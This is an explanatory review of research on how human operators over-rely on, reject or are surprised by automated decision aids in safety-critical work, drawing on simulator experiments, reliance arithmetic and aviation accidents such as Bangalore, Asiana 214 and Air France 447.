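# Designing AI tools around operators, and training operators to use them, in safety-critical work

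## What do misuse, complacency and automation surprise mean?

The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew trusted it and did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, Lee and See (2004) contrast this case with the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

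Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. In safety-critical work it is often a decision aid, software that alerts, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. AI decision support is a decision aid that uses machine learning. Operators are the people who work with these systems, such as pilots, air-defence crews, clinicians, control-room staff and drivers. The degree of automation is how much of a task, from sensing to deciding to acting, the machine performs. It is low for a collision warning and high for an autopilot that lands the aircraft.

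There are two main ways to reduce the failures described below. Engineers can change the tool through user-centred design, which starts from the operator's work and includes repeated tests with real operators. Employers can also train operators, for instance with failure-exposure training, in which operators experience actual automation errors rather than only being told that errors can occur. To judge how well either approach works, we need to know which failure it is meant to reduce, but the names for these failures overlap.

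### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Use, the neutral term, means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, in which the operator relies on automation more than its performance in the situation warrants and so monitors it poorly or makes a biased decision. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertent, since people usually do not know they are violating an assumption the automation depends on.

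Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley attribute it mostly to false alarms, which they blame on designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm always detects it but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks, the operator hears about eleven alarms, and ten of them are false. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will probably ignore the real one too. Algorithm aversion is a narrower kind of disuse, in which someone rejects sound advice because it comes from an algorithm, whatever the algorithm's record.

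Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. A hospital might, for example, put an alarm on every bed and then cut the staff who used to watch the patients. If a nurse later mutes the alarms, an investigator who looks only at the nurse will record disuse and miss the decision that led to it. Parasuraman and Riley argue more generally that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

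Operators can also depend on an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance on silence means carrying on when it doesn't, assuming it would have sounded if something were wrong. Making an alarm more sensitive reduces missed faults but increases false alarms, so operators can trust its silence more and its warnings less. The operator with the eleven alarms above has good reason to rely on silence and rather little reason to comply.

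### Complacency, automation bias and automation surprise

Complacency is checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes call for. A very reliable device in a low-stakes job needs little checking, so an operator who rarely checks it is not necessarily complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

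Automation bias is letting an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A doctor shows it when she accepts a suggested diagnosis even though laboratory values on the same screen contradict it. She may have looked at the screen often, but she did not weigh the evidence on it.

These habits lead to two sorts of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is following an aid's wrong recommendation. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examines how people respond when an aid fails for the first time after a long run of correct performance. It links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. This pairing is useful but imperfect, because a radiologist who stops searching a scan when the software marks nothing has made an omission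 error and has also let the output replace her own search. The 2010 review notes that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately, and offers a single model for both. Keeping the two terms is still useful in practice because complacency shows up in how often an operator looks at the evidence, and automation bias in how the operator uses it.

Automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. It can happen even to an operator who is watching closely and has little trust in the machine, because it comes from misunderstanding what the machine is doing. The cause is often a mode, a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input. On many cars, the same button raises the set speed when cruise control is engaged and resumes the last stored speed when it is on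 standby. A driver who has lost track of the mode can press the button to go slightly faster and make the car accelerate hard, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Checking more often will not help this driver much unless the display shows the mode clearly and the driver knows what it implies. Automation can surprise highly trained pilots for the same reason.

### Trust, reliance and "teammates"

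Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour. An operator's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an autopilot but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

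Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual performance. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, which may lead to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, which may lead to disuse. They also define resolution as how sharply trust responds to differences in capability, and specificity as whether trust attaches to particular functions and modes. Resolution is poor if a sensor becomes far less accurate in fog and the operator's trust barely changes. Trust is specific when a pilot trusts the altitude hold but doubts the automatic landing. A single overall trust rating on a questionnaire can hide both poor resolution and poor specificity.

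Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, give another reason to be cautious about questionnaires. People may express high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them, and they may have to rely on a system they do not trust. Neither case shows whether they can tell the system's good advice from its bad. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly laypeople and crowd workers, so the results may not carry over to a control room or an intensive-care ward.

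Much of this research is now called human-AI teaming, in which a person and an AI system work together on one task. Researchers hope the pair will do better than either would alone, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call complementary performance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They note that many studies have instead found that the pair does worse than the AI alone. Researchers also disagree about whether the machine can be a "teammate". Those who favour the word point to systems that divide up work with a person and adapt to what that person does. Critics answer that a machine has no stake in the outcome and cannot be responsible for it, and that the word invites operators to trust software as they would a colleague.

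### The four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or reject it.

| | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate self-reliance |

The table also covers an aid's silence, if we read silence as advice that all is well. An omission error then belongs in the same cell as a commission error, because in both the operator went along with a wrong output. A single case in that cell does not prove misuse in the strict sense. An operator may well be right to follow an aid that is correct 99 times in 100, even on the occasion when it is wrong. Only the pattern over many cases shows whether the operator relies on the aid more than its performance warrants.

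The table is also hard to fill in because an operator who independently reaches the same answer as the aid has not relied on it. Most experimenters therefore have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise; 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines its four outcomes for this procedure and counts only cases where the first decision and the advice differ. It defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. The older way of counting also includes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, although the advice may have changed nothing. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. The stricter count is hard to apply outside the laboratory because a pilot, for example, does not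 record a first answer before a warning comes on.

### Less misuse, worse result

An invented example shows why misuse and outcome need separate measures. An aid gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. Operator A always follows it. Operator B checks it and corrects 6 of its 10 errors, but also wrongly rejects 9 of its 90 correct answers.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90 | 81 |
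| Right advice rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 6 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **90** | **87** |

B follows wrong advice less than half as often as A but still ends up three cases behind, because B has nine times as many chances to reject a right answer as to catch a wrong one. An operator's score is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is the share of cases the aid gets right, *c* is the share of its errors that the operator catches, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the operator rejects. This exceeds *p*, the score for blind following, only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.9, *c*/*f* must exceed 9, but B's is 0.6/0.1, or 6. When *p* is 0.99, it must exceed 99. Even an operator who caught every error of such an aid would score lower than one who followed it blindly if she rejected more than about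 1% of its right answers.

This comparison assumes that the two mistakes are equally harmful, which is seldom true in safety-critical work. When an aid declares scans clear of tumours, following a wrong clearance may leave a cancer untreated, while rejecting a correct one leads to a second reading. If the first mistake is ten times as harmful as the second, A's errors do 100 units of harm and B's do 49. B ranks above A whenever following wrong advice is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A's lead grows if rejecting right advice is the more harmful mistake, as when an air-defence crew dismisses a correct warning of an incoming missile. Ranking the operators therefore requires first judging how harmful each mistake is.

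How often an operator follows the aid is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and a person who follows it in 66.7% of cases. If the person overrides only wrong recommendations, the final accuracy is 100%; if they override only right ones, it is 33.3%. By the same reasoning, operator B, who follows the aid in 85 cases, could have scored anywhere from 75 to 95.

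Guo and colleagues use this gap to separate two sources of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. In an idealised version for operator B, a perfect score is 100. She rejects 15 outputs when only 10 are wrong, so she would lose 5 points even if she chose as well as possible which ones to reject. She loses the other 8 by choosing badly. Their actual method compares people with a less demanding standard, the best a rational decision-maker could do with the information available, which is usually short of perfection. It also measures losses by the consequences of errors rather than their number.

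The split matters because the remedies differ. Someone with a mistaken idea of how accurate the AI is may only need to see its record, whereas someone who knows the record and still picks the wrong cases may need a better display or a stronger reason to examine each one. A rise in the overall score does not show which of these has improved. Schoeffer et al. show in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people can raise their expected accuracy by blindly following more advice, without getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and that two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy while affecting reliance very differently. In this example, a training course that turned every B into an A would raise the average score by three points, but its graduates would catch none of the aid's errors.

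## Why do operators stop checking a machine that usually works?

Suppose an intensive-care nurse treats two patients by hand while an automatic controller adjusts the drug dose of a third. The hands-on work goes wrong within minutes if she neglects it. The controller nearly always has the dose right, so she rarely learns anything new by checking it. She checks it less and less and spends the time on the other two patients. If the controller fails after she has stopped checking it, she could miss the failure, because the only sign is on its display.

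According to the attentional account of complacency, operators miss a machine's rare failures because they have several tasks competing for their attention. The automated task rarely needs help, so they attend to the tasks that do. If this account is right, operators should catch the failures again once the competing tasks are removed, however reliable the machine is. That prediction does not follow from explanations that blame lazy or gullible operators.

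### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, forty people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

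After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable, as the attentional account predicts.

The main contrast here is between automation whose reliability stays constant and automation whose reliability changes, which is not quite the same as the contrast between good and bad automation. When a routine gets worse in alternate ten-minute periods, its operator keeps seeing that it can fail. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) interpret the 1993 result as showing that complacency was greatest when reliability was both high and constant. They also cite an experiment in which people caught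 more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task manually. This suggests that even mediocre automation draws some attention away from the task.

People's inability to watch anything for long does not explain the 1993 result, because people who only had to monitor did well. That limit probably does matter on a long night shift, and *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans.

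Eye-tracking studies suggest the same cause. According to Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But when two groups of experimenters moved the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, operators were still complacent. Better placement is not enough to prevent complacency, because an operator can have a display directly in front of her and still attend to something else.

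*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a model that predicts where operators look. They are more likely to check a display the more it stands out, the more often they expect something to happen there and the more the task it serves matters, and less likely the more effort it takes to look. When a machine is reliable, its operators have little reason to expect anything to happen. The model therefore predicts that they will rarely look at a display that seldom changes and sits at the edge of their view, even if they value what it shows.

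### The same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked in a 1999 paper whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have caught. In their experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft aligned with a moving circle, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red.

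Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
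| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. This is a conservative measure, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions they received. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

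The aided group still did better overall. It got about 11 more events right where the aid was right and about six fewer where the aid failed. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) puts the reliability below which aids tend to become a liability at 70 to 75%. But the total counts every event equally, and in a real cockpit one of the missed events might be an engine fire and most of the others routine radio calls.

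On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. In Lee and See's terms they distrusted the aid, yet they still relied on it too much. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone planning a remedy, because a briefing that lowered their opinion of the aid further would have made their beliefs less accurate, and there is little reason to think it would have made them look at the gauges.

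The tracking scores fit the attentional account less well. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but Skitka found no significant difference. The aided students also didn't find the work any easier. Skitka offered several other explanations, reported in the trade publication Aviation Today: people like mental short cuts, they make less effort and feel less responsible when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as an authority. Reduced effort would explain why the freed attention did not improve the students' tracking. But both groups said they had tried equally hard, although people may not judge their own effort well.

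Experienced pilots make the same mistake. In another simulator study that Aviation Today describes, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet the same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

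People do sometimes recognise wrong advice, though. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed an aid's recommended manoeuvre on 75.3% of the trials where it was correct, but still followed it on 56.6% of those where it was wrong.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Skitka's experiment could not fairly compare the two kinds of failure because the students had been dealing with both throughout. Wickens and colleagues compared them at the aid's first failure. Participants ran a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults. The aid gave them perfect support for several trials, long enough for them to come to depend on it. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

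While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with less workload. Both kinds of failure undid some of these gains. People whose aid stopped working took longer and were modestly less accurate, but accuracy fell far more among those whose aid was wrong.

A likely reason is that operators notice when advice is missing. An operator who gets no suggested diagnosis for a fault knows she must diagnose it herself. She is slow because she is out of practice or has not been following the system, but she does the work. Wrong advice looks like all the correct advice before it, so nothing prompts her to start the diagnosis that would expose the error.

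This reasoning applies less well to a simple alarm, because when an alarm fails to sound, the operator may not know there is anything to diagnose. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier studies of alerting systems also found false alarms more harmful than misses, but in those systems the harm comes through disuse. They recommend that a decision aid indicate when its confidence is low.

### One model for both habits

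Complacency and automation bias seem to share a cause. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both with a single model centred on attention. Characteristics of the operator, such as trust in machines, interact with those of the situation, such as workload, and those of the automation, such as reliability. Together they influence how much attention the operator gives to the information that would reveal an error. Complacency results when she neglects the process that the machine controls, and automation bias results when she neglects the evidence behind a recommendation.

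An operator's reasons for checking a machine change as the work goes on. Suppose an air traffic controller accepts an automated aid's advice without checking it, and the advice is right. She has saved a few seconds and nothing bad has happened, so she has slightly more reason to skip the next check. Because the aid is usually right, this happens over and over. Only noticing a failure gives her more reason to check, and the less she checks, the fewer failures she notices.

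This would explain why experience offers so little protection. The 2010 review finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. When a machine usually works, practice mostly gives operators more experience of not needing to check it. The review reaches a similar conclusion about training and instructions as a cure for automation bias, though later evidence on training complicates this.

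Some people may be more prone to complacency than others, but the evidence for this is thin. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 online respondents a new questionnaire about automation, and asked how often they would check it in imagined situations. Attitudes towards monitoring accounted for about 18% of the variation in this intended checking (a correlation of 0.42 in size). Attitudes towards using automation to lighten one's workload were not significantly related to it. These results only cover what people said they would do, and the engine-fire study is a good reason not to assume that they would do it.

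The model also does not cover every case in which a person with an aid misses something. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several other causes of such omission errors. Each false prompt from a sensitive tool takes time to examine, so an operator who is short of time and takes every prompt seriously may not finish her own search, and may miss something as a result. Another operator may become less cautious, waiting to see whether the tool marks a faint warning sign that she would have acted on without it. Alberdi and colleagues developed these ideas from a study of breast screening, where they found that an aid could increase errors even among users who said they mistrusted it. An investigator who blames each such miss on complacency will recommend more vigilance to people who may already be working too hard.

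### When is it rational not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued that checking a machine only rarely may be the right policy. An operator with several things to watch has to leave each of them unwatched some of the time, so even with the best possible schedule, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Calling her complacent implies that she should have checked more. To show that, an investigator needs a standard of optimal checking and evidence that she fell below it, not just a missed failure.

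Some researchers have instead inferred complacency only where an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular, since it partly defines complacency by the error it is supposed to explain. It also makes the label depend on luck, because if two operators check equally rarely, only the one whose machine fails would count as complacent. Alberdi and colleagues report Moray's further complaint that the term suggests the operator is at fault when the problem often lies in the tool.

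A simple version of the standard compares what a check is expected to save with what it costs. Checking pays when

(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > cost of checking.

Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a check uses 1 unit and catches 80% of errors. If the machine is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a check saves 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4 units on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the machine is wrong in 0.05% of cases, a check saves only 0.4 units on average, so checking is not worthwhile. Checking breaks even when the machine is wrong in one case in 800.

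The other terms matter just as much. Checking the less reliable machine stops being worthwhile if a check catches fewer than one error in five, which could easily happen if the screen hides the relevant data. Checking the more reliable one becomes worthwhile if the loss exceeds 2,500. The cost of a check also depends on what else the operator has to do. If a busy period raises it from 1 to 5, even the less reliable machine is no longer worth checking. This might be why complacency appears when people have several tasks and disappears when they have one, since a check is equally valuable in both cases but takes attention from other work only in the first.

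The students in Skitka's experiment are harder to defend on these grounds. The gauges were always accurate, so a check would almost certainly have revealed an error, and the students believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. The unaided students had to watch the gauges all the time but tracked the target about as well as the aided ones, which suggests that looking at the gauges interfered little with tracking. By this standard, the aided students probably checked too seldom. This is uncertain because nobody measured how much time or effort a glance took, and a mistake in a student experiment has no real consequences.

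Researchers have also tried to calculate the optimal rate for a task like the one in the 1993 experiment. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Applied to earlier data, the model gave higher penalties to the way people monitored automation that was constantly and highly reliable. This supports the claim that they were complacent. However, the best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, which conflicts with the formula above, where the best policy depends directly on the error rate. Whether operators count as complacent therefore depends partly on how the analyst defines the penalties.

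### What the formula leaves out

An operator seldom knows the chance of error that the formula requires. Even if she is told the figure, her own experience may suggest a different one. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, gives the example of a failure that has a rate of 0.1% across all users but that a typical user never meets. If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who has used it 500 times has about a 61% chance of never having seen it fail. In the example above, with a break-even point of one in 800, she should check this machine every time, but she can't tell that from her experience.

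A single error rate also hides differences between situations. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases in bad weather and 0.01% in good weather, and 4% of its use is in bad weather. Its overall error rate is about 0.05%, which is too low to justify checking. But in bad weather the expected benefit of a check is 8 times the effort it takes, while in good weather it is only 0.08 times. The best policy is to check every case in bad weather and none in good weather. An operator can follow it only if she knows which conditions the machine handles badly.

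Checking can also do harm. The formula has no term for right answers that an operator overturns after checking, and operator B in the earlier example rejected nine. If checking leads someone to reject 1% of right answers, and each such mistake carries a loss of 100, the total loss from a check in the example rises from 1 to about 2. The formula also leaves out benefits, since an operator who checks regularly has a better idea of what the system is doing if she suddenly has to take over.

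A check takes the operator's own time and effort, but most of the harm from an uncaught error may fall on a patient or on passengers. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 units of loss fall on her, through blame, injury or distress. For the machine that is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a check then reduces her expected loss by 0.4 units, which is less than the 1 unit of effort it takes, although it reduces everyone's combined expected loss by 4 units. If she considers only her own interests, she will not check. Most professionals care about the people who depend on them, but a manager can create the same gap between the operator's interests and everyone's by setting staffing levels or output targets that make checks harder for her while others bear the risk.

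Even an operator who weighs everyone's losses equally can leave the public less safe when the machine improves. In 10,000 cases, a machine with an error rate of 0.5% makes 50 errors. Checking is worth the effort, so she catches 40 of them and 10 get through. If engineers reduce the error rate to 0.12%, just below the break-even point, the machine makes only 12 errors, but checking is no longer worth the effort, so all 12 get through. The machine is four times as reliable, but there are 20% more accidents. By the formula this is still an improvement, because the operator avoids 10,000 checks, but the passengers don't benefit from the work she avoids.

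## Why does automation surprise trained pilots?

Checking a machine helps only if the operator can then predict what the machine will do next. On a modern flight deck, that can be hard even for a pilot who looks at the right display. In the late 1980s, cockpit automation researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, followed up with a survey, observations of pilots in training and a simulator experiment.

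### How a surprise develops

Most of Sarter and Woods's work concerns the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. Pilots instruct it by typing the route and planned descent into a keyboard unit with many screen pages, and by dialing altitudes, speeds and headings into a panel of knobs. The mode they then select determines which of these targets the aircraft follows and how. Sarter and Woods studied the Boeing 737-300, which offered at least five ways to change altitude.

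Early automation changed mode only when a pilot told it to. The flight management system also changes mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches an unsafe condition. Suppose a pilot selects a fixed rate of climb that the engines can't sustain. The airspeed falls, and the system switches to a mode that prioritizes airspeed. This keeps the aircraft safe, but the rate of climb can change sharply when nobody has touched anything. The main sign of the switch is a small label on the flight display.

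An earlier instruction can have the same effect. In one incident from the survey, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so, but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level with all the automation on. By the time the pilots worked out why and started down, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

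The pilots' understanding of the flight had differed from the computer's data since they levelled off, but the difference had no visible effect until the descent was due. No equipment had failed. Pilots often discover such differences from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display that could have warned them.

Some displays make the divergence hard to see even for a pilot who is looking for it. In one airliner, pilots used the same window to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, so a pilot had to read a separate indication to know which she had selected.

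Sarter and Woods trace most surprises to weak feedback and to gaps in pilots' understanding of how the automation's modes work and interact. These two problems make each other worse. A pilot who misunderstands a mode does not know which indication to look for, and if the display gives her little feedback, she may fly for years without discovering her mistake.

### Mode awareness in the simulator

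Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what it will make the aircraft do next. To test it, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training for one. The researchers included the situations that had caused trouble in the earlier studies and asked the pilots questions during quiet parts of the flight.

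Few pilots had difficulty with routine work such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern, but they did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, moves the thrust levers towards take-off thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back below that speed without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it.

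Three of the 16 realised their omission as soon as the researchers asked about it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not use when they matter. One of the four who answered correctly thought that disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. However, the pilots were only describing what they would do. Two suggested holding the levers back by hand, and in a real aircraft others might have done the same once they felt the levers move.

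Two events on the final approach caused similar trouble. If controllers tell a crew to turn away from another aircraft, the pilots may have to leave the automatic approach mode at once. Only three pilots could name all three ways to do this, and 14 suggested at least one that would not work. The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the signal's indicator disappeared from the flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

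Experience did help with some things. Five of the six newer pilots at least once entered a new target and forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Pilots notice that kind of slip on ordinary flights and learn from it. But a pilot who never meets an unusual situation gets no sign that she would handle it badly. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Pilots can also avoid the parts of the system they understand poorly by relying on a few familiar modes, which works until a situation requires another one.

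The results show that pilots can be proficient in daily work and still lack knowledge they would need in an emergency. They do not show how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose events they expected to be difficult.

### Where pilots look

A pilot may miss a mode change because she doesn't look at the label, or because she looks and doesn't grasp what it means. Researchers recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight and found both problems. The pilots watched basic flight data far more than the indicators showing how the automation was set. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic changes. At other times they looked at a mode label but did not work out what the mode would make the aircraft do.

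Eye movements are therefore an imperfect measure of awareness. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman point out that an operator may look at an indication without understanding it, or know something without having looked at it. For instance, a pilot who feels the aircraft level off may correctly infer the mode change. In another eye-tracking experiment, crews relied little on the mode labels and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways.

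These pilots may not have known when to look at the mode labels, which can look like complacency in the sense of the previous section. Sarter and Woods argue that a pilot does not need to watch the labels continuously, because little changes during most of a flight. She needs to look when a change is due, so she has to be able to predict it. In their experiment, only five of the 20 pilots could predict the two most important mode indications during take-off. Telling the other 15 to monitor more carefully would do little unless they also learned what to expect and when.

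### How often it happens

Automation surprises are common but seldom serious. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of these put the aircraft into an undesired state, and a pilot could expect a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

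The median pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every hundred flights. Because surprises are this frequent and nearly all end harmlessly, an airline has many chances to learn which modes confuse its crews, but the crews may also learn that a surprise is nothing to worry about.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) uses the same survey to compare two explanations. Under Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model, surprises would result from too much trust. Under a sensemaking model, a pilot interprets what she sees through her current understanding of the situation until the mismatch between the two becomes too large to ignore. The paper finds that the answers fit the sensemaking model better. Of the pilots who described a surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% had learned of it from an alert and 5% from the other pilot. About 59% said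 their trust in the automation had not changed afterwards, although the attention model implies that one failure can reduce trust considerably.

When asked what had caused the surprise, pilots named too much trust or complacency in 38 of 180 cases (21%) and a system malfunction in 63%. The paper counts these reported malfunctions as failures to understand the system, on the grounds that aircraft systems are very reliable. This interpretation of the pilots' answers is plausible, but it favours the model that the paper supports. Any such survey can also reveal only so much about complacency, because misuse is usually inadvertent and pilots cannot report a surprise they never noticed.

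### Bangalore and San Francisco

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods use the crash to show how a pilot can select a mode by accident. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the nose moves up or down to hold the chosen speed, and any altitude limits the crew has programmed no longer apply. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, within 200 feet of its previous target, although doing the same thing a little earlier would not have changed the mode.

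Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within those 200 feet. If so, he had no reason to expect a mode change or look for one. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending steeply. Ten seconds before impact, the crew realised what had happened, but it was too late for the engines to recover.

A similar loss of thrust led to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that struck the sea wall in front of a San Francisco runway on 6 July 2013. The crew were too high on a visual approach in good weather. The pilot flying the aircraft selected a mode that started a climb towards an altitude set on the panel, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This combination put the autothrottle into a hold mode, and it stopped controlling airspeed. The speed fell well below the target before the crew reacted.

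A label showed that the autothrottle was in hold mode, and the main flight displays clearly showed the airspeed falling. The pilot, who was new to the 777 and flying with an instructor, believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow, as it does in most other modes. US investigators blamed the crew for mismanaging the approach, failing to monitor airspeed and starting a go-around too late. They also found that the automation was complex and that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had described it inadequately.

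### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises the French investigation, which found that ice caused the aircraft's speed measurements to disagree and the autopilot shut off. The crew's control inputs then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the crew never recovered from it.

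The automation had handed over control at night, at cruising altitude and with unreliable speed readings. Kahn and colleagues describe a flurry of alerts that made it very hard for the crew to recognise what was happening. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. The stall warning sounded for a long time, but the system treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the warning while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

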